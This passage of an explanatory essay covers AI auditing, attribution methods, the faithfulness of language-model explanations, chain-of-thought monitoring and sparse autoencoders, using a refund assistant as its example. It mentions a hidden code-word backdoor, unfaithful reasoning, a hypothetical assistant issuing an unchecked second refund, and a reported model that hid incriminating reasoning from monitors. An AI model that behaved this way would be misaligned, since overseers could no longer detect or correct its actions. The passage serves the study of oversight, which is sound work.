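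Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. The first matches the best practice when they wrote. At the second, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, because a change to the model or its software can make those conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A shop that rents a model would need to know whether an audit covered the version it was using.

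### Claims that tests cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now want assurances that no test of outputs can give. They accept that such tests can show that a model has a certain ability, or establish bounds on its bias and its sensitivity to specified changes. But they think examiners need evidence from inside the model to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive people.

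It is easier to show that a behaviour is present than that it is absent. One successful exchange proves that a refund assistant can process exchanges. But if someone had secretly trained it to approve any claim containing a certain code word, it could still pass every test that didn't include the word, like the switching systems in Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

The shop may not need proof that no such rule exists, because the rule does no harm if the word never appears in real claims. Proof matters much more if an attacker could know the word, or if a single failure would be a disaster.

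Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, codes and other frameworks to find out how often governments ask for more than outsiders can check. They rated three red, meaning that outsiders lack the access they would need, including a Californian bill that never became law. They rated sixteen amber, meaning that special access arrangements could partly close the gap. They rated Singapore's framework partly green because many of its claims concern things that tests can measure, such as bias. They did not rate the last, a United Nations resolution.

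This inventory is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original texts. They define a gap as a difference between the access that the accepted evidence requires and the access outsiders have. By that definition, a framework that accepts tests of outputs should have no gap, but eight such frameworks are rated amber. The ratings therefore depend partly on Seth and Sankarapu's view of what each framework ought to establish. Their argument about hidden properties does not depend on these ratings.

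Defenders of testing can reply that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices without proof that they are free of every possible fault. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know more about how those products fail than about how AI systems fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions the products meet. This distinction is reasonable for a general-purpose model but less convincing for a refund assistant that can use only a few tools and cannot pay out more than the price of an order.

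Seth and Sankarapu also admit that methods for studying a model's internals are not yet mature enough to fill the gap. A repeatable result may still give the wrong account of how the model works, and a developer could train a model to pass the inspection.

One proposal is for voluntary trials in which an outside examiner tries to reproduce a developer's internal evidence on secure hardware and publishes the result even if the attempt fails. The evidence would come from reading a property from the model's activations, altering parts of the network to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after safety training. Its proponents think some of these checks are already possible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set is not possible for models with more than 400 billion. If the trials do not produce repeatable results, they think governments should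 ask developers to support narrower claims.

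## Do explanations of one decision predict the next?

A shop that cannot inspect its assistant's network can still ask for an explanation of each decision. Separate software can score how much each fact about a claim mattered. The assistant can also write out its reasoning before it decides or justify its decision afterwards. Both kinds of explanation can sound convincing but be wrong, so the shop needs to check whether they help people predict what the assistant does next.

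### Guessing the next decision

Suppose the assistant refuses a claim for a kettle bought 45 days ago. A tester asks an employee to predict what the assistant would decide if the kettle had been bought 20 days ago. The employee guesses once before reading the assistant's explanation for the refusal and once after. If employees guess better after reading the explanations, the explanations contain information about other decisions.

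Researchers call a system simulatable if people can predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people study examples and predict the system's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and explanation, and predict the output for an altered version of that input, as the employee does with the kettle.

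The guesses made without an explanation matter because many altered claims get the same decision as the original. An employee who always predicts "the same again" might be right 70% of the time. If explanations raise this to 79%, they add 9 percentage points out of a possible 30. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this fraction the normalized simulatability gain:

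gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A gain of 100% means the explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative gain means they mislead people.

### Dividing the credit between two factors

Feature attribution is the most common way to explain a decision from outside. It gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game fairly among cooperating players.

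Suppose a refund model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and the shop pays if the score is at least 0.6. Factor A is that the customer has a receipt, and factor B is that she bought the item less than 30 days ago. Two models score the four possible kinds of claim like this:

| Claim | Model 1 | Decision | Model 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.2 | refuse | 0.2 | refuse |
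| A only (receipt, but late) | 0.5 | refuse | 0.65 | refund |
| B only (in time, no receipt) | 0.3 | refuse | 0.45 | refuse |
| Both | 0.9 | refund | 0.9 | refund |

A customer with a receipt and a recent purchase gets a refund from both models. Shapley values explain model 1's decision by starting from a claim with neither factor and adding the factors one at a time. If the receipt comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. The receipt's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.45. The recent purchase adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between this claim's score and the score of a claim with neither factor.

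In model 2, the receipt adds 0.45 in either order and the recent purchase adds 0.25. The customer would therefore receive the same explanation from both models, with 0.45 for her receipt and 0.25 for her recent purchase.

But the models follow different rules. Model 1 applies the shop's policy and pays a claim only if it has a receipt and the purchase was recent. Model 2 pays any claim with a receipt, a shortcut that an assistant could have learned from the shop's past claims. Model 2 would pay a late claim with a receipt and Model 1 would reject it, but an employee who has only the two attributions cannot tell which model she is dealing with.

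The attributions lose this information because they reduce four scores to a starting point and two numbers. In model 1, the receipt alone adds 0.3, the recent purchase alone adds 0.1, and having both adds 0.3 beyond the sum of those effects. Shapley's method splits that extra 0.3 equally between the two factors, while model 2 has no extra amount to split.

A separate number for the pair would show the difference. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for groups of features can represent some very simple functions of related features that ordinary linear attributions cannot. But the number of possible groups soon becomes far larger than a customer or an employee could read.

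### What the software does when a factor is "missing"

A real model needs a value for every factor, so the software must substitute one for any factor it treats as absent. SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, takes substitutes from a set of other cases, called the baseline. For example, it might replace the customer's purchase date with dates from past claims and average the resulting scores. With many factors, running every combination would take too long, so SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of combinations.

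Integrated Gradients, another popular method, usually compares the claim with a single reference case, such as one where every factor is zero. It moves from that case to the claim in small steps and adds up how strongly the score responds to each factor along the way.

Other methods describe only how the model scores claims similar to the one being explained. The gradient measures how steeply the score changes with a very slight change in one factor. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the claim. LIME also runs the model on altered copies, then fits a weighted sum that gives roughly the same scores.

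### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these methods can fail even at basic questions about the case they explain. Suppose an employee wants to know whether a slightly higher price would raise or lower a claim's score. She sees only the attribution for the price. The theorem covers her situation under four conditions:

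- The method is complete, which means that its attributions add up to the difference between this claim's score and the average score over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up separate effects of each factor, each factor's attribution is what the method would give for that effect alone.
- The factor can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about.
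- The model could be any member of a family flexible enough to behave in either way near this claim and to take many simple shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose the employee uses an attribution from either method to judge whether the model's score rises or falls with the price near this claim. Her lowest probability of being right across all models whose score rises, plus her lowest across all models whose score falls, is at most 1, however she uses the attribution. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

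The reason is easiest to see when price is the only factor. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the score at this price minus the average score over the baseline. Suppose two models both score a $50 item at 0.7 and average 0.5 over past claims, so the attribution is +0.2 for each. Between $45 and $55, one model's score could still rise with price while the other's falls, because scores outside that range can keep both averages at 0.5. If the average were also 0.7, the attribution would be zero, even if a change of a few dollars would reverse the decision.

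The two models with receipts fail for a different reason. Their factors have only two values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The method loses the information when it divides the factors' joint effect between them.

This worst-case result shows that an attribution alone guarantees nothing when the model could be any member of a flexible family, but training might produce mostly models for which attributions work well. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the attributions to judge whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output, and whether the output depended much on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment.

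The networks were small and none was a language model, so the experiments do not show how often attributions would fail for a refund assistant. They are still good evidence that the theorem matters in practice. Results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the reference case, and nobody can choose the right reference for a given question in advance without already knowing a good deal about the model.

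### What still works

The theorem does not rule out every use of these methods. If the model is a weighted sum, they all recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, because it does not depend on distant cases. But the shop cannot use it to predict what happens when a purchase date moves by a month. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, but on the images they did about as poorly as the other methods.

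The most dependable method is to run the model again on altered inputs. To tell model 1 from model 2, the shop only has to submit a late claim with a receipt. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough runs can answer such questions with any desired confidence if the output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a few suspected factors but not for every combination of words in a customer's message.

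Attributions can still suggest which factors to test. If SHAP gives a large value to the hospital's metal token in an X-ray, a doctor can cover the token and run the network again to test whether the prediction depends on it.

### What happened when people tried to use explanations

Hase and Bansal ran one of the first careful experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted each network's outputs before and after seeing explanations of one of five types, making 2,166 predictions in total.

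In the forward tests, students had to predict the network's answers on examples other than the ones explained, so an explanation could not reveal the answer. The researchers also chose examples on which the networks were right and wrong equally often, so a student could not succeed by working out the true answer and assuming that the network had found it too.

LIME raised accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Explanations that showed a similar known example, called a prototype, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points. No other method clearly helped. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons in these two analyses, so about one would have passed the usual significance threshold by chance even if no method worked. They could also have missed real benefits, because the margins of error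 were wide.

In one failure, the network judged a film review positive, and the explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for that judgement. The researchers then replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed a few other words. The explanation no longer applied, so students had no way to know that the network would now judge the review negative. If a refund assistant explained "you have a receipt, so I approved this", employees would be just as unsure how it would treat customers without one.

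The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. A shop that asks its staff which explanations they like best may therefore choose ones that do not help them.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People may be able to predict a system and still miss its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's formula, while the rest saw only its predicted price. All four versions predicted the same price for the apartments used to compare the groups, so any difference in behaviour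 came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-factor model, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, so its prediction was far too high for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. When the researchers displayed a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference almost disappeared. This suggests that seeing the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

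The shop should therefore test separately whether its employees can predict a decision and whether they can recognise a bad one.

### How accurate does an explanation need to be?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a more recent study, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people charts of values changing over time, each with a highlighted region like those that attribution methods produce. A simulated AI sorted the charts into two classes based on a known part of each chart. The highlighting overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Each person practised on 20 charts, seeing the AI's answer after every guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 new charts without feedback.

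People predicted less accurately with 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct highlighting. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Improving an attribution method from 85% to 90% accuracy may therefore not help its users.

Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Highlighting shows which parts of a chart the AI used but not what pattern it was detecting there, and many participants never worked that out. When the researchers asked what the AI was using, some participants who had predicted accurately described the wrong pattern. They had learned something that worked on these charts but might not have worked on other kinds.

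This experiment was easier than the shop's problem in one respect, because participants saw the correct region highlighted on each new chart before making their prediction. An employee predicting how the assistant will treat a future claim has only explanations of earlier claims. But she knows more about refunds than the participants knew about meaningless charts, which could help her understand an explanation.

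### When a model explains itself

A language model can explain its decisions in ordinary sentences, either in the reasoning it writes before an answer (its chain of thought) or in a justification it writes afterwards. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output.

Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful by adding a hint to the input. Suppose the assistant refuses a claim, but approves the same claim when the shop adds a note saying that a colleague would approve it. If this happens in repeated runs, the note changed the decision, and an explanation of the approval that mentions only the receipt and the purchase date leaves out a cause.

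*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that language models can write plausible reasoning for answers that actually came from superficial cues in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length, counting how often a model's reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. They found that it did not always do so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study, which found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models not trained to reason at length. That study used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

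Another approach is to alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and found that models could often still reach the right answer. If a serious mistake in one step leaves the final answer unchanged, the answer probably did not depend on that step. The reasoning matters more for some models and tasks than for others, so a result for arithmetic may not apply to refunds.

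Models also give unfaithful explanations when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be a rationalisation. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

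These results show that an explanation cannot be treated as a record of the computation, but they do not show how often explanations are wrong in normal use. A hint test counts only cases in which a hint changed the answer, and researchers choose hints that are likely to change it. Mayne and colleagues add that such hints change newer models' answers less often, which leaves fewer cases for testing whether the models' explanations mention the hint.

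*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations can also vary from run to run. The assistant might tell the shop on Monday that a claim was late and on Tuesday that the same claim lacked a receipt, so one run is not enough to judge the assistant's faithfulness.

### Self-explanations do help with prediction

Mayne and colleagues offer the strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no decisions about people described in short profiles and to explain each one. The questions included whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave and what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. Five other language models then predicted each model's decision about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. In most datasets, the two cases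 came from real data and differed in at most two facts.

Explanations improved the predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain was 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the errors the predictors would otherwise have made. The results were similar when the researchers used the models' chains of thought.

The benefit varied widely by topic. It was 43% for decisions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted wrongly. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation. The rate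 was about 7% for the larger models.

Some errors were unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question cannot be predicted perfectly. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly to estimate the highest possible gain. It was 78% for one Qwen model, whose explanations achieved 36%, and 91% for a Gemma model, whose explanations achieved 35%. Inconsistency therefore accounted for some of the failures, but the explanations also left out a lot of useful information.

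To test whether the explanations contained anything only the model itself could know, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the best GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take this consistent drop as a sign that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But the other models' explanations still provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so what helped the predictors was mostly a sensible account of why someone might make that decision.

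### Do people benefit as much?

Mayne and colleagues used language models to make the predictions, and people may benefit less from the same explanations. For *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) altered yes-or-no questions in seven ways and asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. With GPT-4's explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

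The study was too small to establish a two-point gain, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it was out of proportion to any improvement. A persuasive detail could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

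Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the volunteers could apply to the new question, and less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. The shop could therefore ask its assistant for explanations that state a rule, such as "I refuse all claims made more than 30 days after delivery", and then check whether the assistant follows it.

In the same study, explanations also helped language models make predictions, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time. Companies that test explanations on language models to save money may therefore overestimate how much their employees will learn. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also finds that language models can make predictions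 without using the explanation, so a correct prediction is weaker evidence that the explanation helped.

The same paper reviews work, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), that put attributions into words and compared them with reasons the models wrote themselves. The models' own reasoning helped predictors substantially more. A sentence can state a condition, such as "only if the claim also has a receipt", that two separate numbers cannot express.

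### How an incomplete explanation can still predict

Explanations can omit real causes and still help people predict decisions. Suppose the assistant usually follows the 30-day deadline but sometimes refuses a valid claim because the customer's message is angry. Its explanations mention only the deadline. A tester alters 100 claims in various ways, and the assistant's decision stays the same on 60 of them. An employee who always predicts no change would be right 60% of the time. If the deadline determines 90 of the 100 decisions and anger reverses the other 10, an employee who relies on the explanations would be right 90% of the time. The normalized gain is 0.30/0.40, or 75%.

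If the tester changed only the tone of the messages, an employee relying on the same explanations would predict no change every time and miss every decision that an angry tone had reversed. A high score therefore shows only that the explanations cover the causes that varied in the test, which may not include the cause that matters in the next decision.

An explanation can predict decisions well even when it names the wrong cause. Suppose the assistant that checks only for a receipt explains every refusal by saying the purchase was too old. An employee who believed this would correctly predict every decision on claims like the shop's past ones, but would wrongly predict a refusal for every late claim with a receipt.

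Mayne and colleagues took most of their altered cases from existing data because invented ones can be unrealistic, such as a cancer patient with a medically impossible combination of symptoms. This is a good reason, but any coincidence in the data also remains in the test. The shop needs both ordinary claims, to find out how much explanations help from day to day, and deliberately unusual ones, to find out whether the stated reason is the real one.

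A faithful explanation can also be useless for predicting the next decision. "The refusal received a higher score than the refund" is true of every refusal, so it doesn't help anyone predict which claims will be refused. A complete list of billions of multiplications would be perfectly faithful, but no employee could apply it to another claim. A shop that depends on explanations needs to check both whether they are faithful and whether they help with prediction.

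### Reading the reasoning as it happens

Companies also use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This helps predict the rest of the current run more than future runs. If the refund assistant writes that it will issue a second refund because nobody will check, a monitor can stop it before it sends the money.

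Such a monitor can work without a complete account of the computation if the reasoning mentions misbehaviour often enough, and early enough, to act on. A model that has to work through a long plan may have to write some of it down. METR argued in a 2025 post that chains of thought may be highly informative even when they are not strictly faithful. But *Lie to Me* cites research that found a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves key factors out of its reasoning. The same research found large differences between model families, so a shop that changes supplier could lose much of the protection.

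This protection may also weaken as models develop. In 2025, researchers from several organisations described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". Several were from OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack quotes the model card as calling the decline "substantial".

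OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show more about what Astra can do than what it normally does. In the company's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Both results can be true, but they make the evidence harder to interpret, because when a monitor finds fewer problems in a new model, the model may be behaving better or its reasoning may reveal less. To tell which, the company needs evidence beyond the model's reasoning, such as records of what the model did.

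Changes in how companies build models could make this even harder. Fortune (2026) says Astra uses a "looped" design, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times, which lets it do more of its work without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might go further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

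OpenAI says it still aims to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that do not depend on what the model writes. Some of the main candidates measure the network's activations directly.

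## How much of a network's inner workings can be read?

Engineers who have a model's weights can record every activation the network computes while it handles a refund request, but this gives them millions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its behaviour, want to know which of those numbers represent, say, the customer's receipt. For years they have disagreed about whether to look for these meanings in the network's own parts or to train a second program to extract them.

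### What a neuron does

In each layer of a language model, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block called an MLP processes each token separately. Both read from the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each token, and add their results to it.

A neuron is one unit of an MLP block. It computes a number, its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result back to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A neuron "fires" when its activation is large. In many recent models the activation can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron adds its list with the signs reversed. Researchers call each sign a "pole" of the neuron, and the two poles can do different jobs.

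To find out what a neuron detects, researchers collect the texts or pictures that make it fire most strongly and look for something they have in common, but they have often found nothing. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

### Three features in two dimensions

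A polysemantic neuron fires for several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

Suppose a network with two neurons must track three facts about a refund claim: whether the item was a gift from abroad, whether it arrived broken, and whether the customer has moved house. It can store them as three directions on a flat surface, 120 degrees apart. A gift is (1, 0), a broken item is (−0.5, 0.87) and a house move is (−0.5, −0.87). To read a fact back, a later layer multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that fact's pair and adds the two products.

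| Facts in the claim | Stored numbers | Reading for gift | Reading for broken | Reading for moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Broken | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gift and broken | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer treats negative readings as zero, it recovers any single fact perfectly. When two facts occur together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. This works well if the facts are rare. If each occurs independently in 1% of claims, then among claims that contain at least one of them, only about one in 100 contains more than one.

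Neither neuron has a single meaning here. The second is positive for broken items and negative for house moves, which would puzzle someone who studied it alone. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles, so they interfere with each other only a little.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other causes of polysemanticity. For example, a network with two neurons and only two features might store each feature as a mixture of both neurons, even though it has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

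### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers need to recover the directions. Since about 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the first one's activations. It works in these steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Call one such list of numbers x.
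2. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, none of which can be negative.
3. It multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, so it rewards descriptions that use few features. The number λ sets how much this matters. (Each direction has a fixed length, or the autoencoder could cheat by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.)

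In the example above, the activations for a broken item are (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder whose features matched the individual neurons would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87 to reconstruct them, a total of 1.37. An autoencoder with a feature for the "broken" direction would need only that feature, at strength 1. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.137 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so training favours the feature that represents "broken".

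The researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers rated how well a person could explain the neurons and features of a small one-layer model, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

The reconstruction is never perfect, partly because the sparsity term favours some error. In the example, reporting a strength of 0.95 instead of 1 adds 0.0025 to the first term but takes 0.005 off the second. In larger models, the missing part can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a good autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was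 a rough extrapolation, but it suggests the features left out a lot of what the model had learned.

A lower autoencoder loss does not reliably mean more useful features, as Anthropic's researchers noted in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Autoencoders trained on networks that have random weights and have learned nothing can still produce features that score well on common measures. A readable feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned to compute.

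### Changing a part to see what it does

A label based on what makes part of a network fire shows only a correlation. To find out whether that part affects the output, researchers change its activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one fact, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and see how the output changes.

Suppose the assistant scores a refund claim 0.9 with a receipt and 0.2 without one. Engineers rerun the claim without the receipt, but set one neuron to the activation it had when the receipt was included. If the score rises to 0.55, that neuron carries half of the receipt's effect on this claim. Engineers can also switch off part of the network, which researchers call ablation.

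A circuit is a group of parts and connections that together carry out a computation. In the refund assistant, some neurons might fire on the word "receipt", attention might carry this information to the last token, and other neurons might then raise the score for "refund". Engineers could test this explanation by patching each step.

A part may be important even if patching it changes nothing, because another part can do the same work. Patching results also apply only to the inputs the engineers compared. A neuron that matters for a late claim may have no effect on a claim for a broken kettle.

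### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Anthropic showed that sparse autoencoders could work on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers fixed its strength at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features fired on flattery, deception or errors in computer code.

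The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was unexplained. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

The researchers were also cautious about how the features would behave outside the data they had studied. They had trained the autoencoders on ordinary text that included no conversations between a user and an assistant, even though people used Claude for such conversations. A shop that found a feature for "return deadline" this way could not assume that it would mean the same thing during a refund request. A feature that fires on deception may show only that the model is processing text about a liar, not that its own output is deceptive.

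### Simpler tools often worked better

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations. To build one for fraud, the shop would need claims that its staff had marked as honest or fraudulent. It would record the activations for each claim and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. A probe gives no information about the rest of the network, but training one takes little compute, and the shop can choose the exact property it wants to detect.

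In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets. They tested conditions in which readable features ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels and distribution shift. The features sometimes improved results on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers using a few autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

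Neel Nanda, who leads that team, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. These results weaken the case for using autoencoders as detectors. They matter less to the case for using autoencoders to discover unexpected properties, because a probe can only find a property that somebody has already thought of and labelled.

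Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons described a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features did, and built a method for tracing circuits directly in neurons. The method works without an autoencoder, which is a second network with errors of its own.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

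Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks its best-known example misled the field. On 15 October 2026, by then at the AI company Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that he calls a working hypothesis.

He had looked hundreds of times at the pictures that made the cat-and-car neuron fire. When he asked what single feature they might share, he noticed a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

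Cammarata also rejects the only circuit that *Zoom In* offered as an example of superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and the researchers assumed that later neurons recovered it from that combination. He now reports that no later neuron recovers it this way.

Cammarata's broader explanation is that neurons generalise outwards from what they first learn, which he calls "recursive generalization". One language neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

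His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He blames design flaws that made it hard for the deep layers to learn. After he added later design improvements and kept the model size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. One neuron might detect many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for each kind. If lack of room forced networks to pack unrelated things together, the smallest networks should have been the hardest to read. This is a good argument against superposition in the neurons of this image network, although he alone judged what was "easily interpretable".

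A finding about one network does not automatically apply to others. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, individual neurons provided less complete explanations and were harder to understand than combinations of neurons calculated with a standard statistical method. AlexNet may have design faults like those of the original InceptionV1, but this would need to be tested.

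### The 90% estimate

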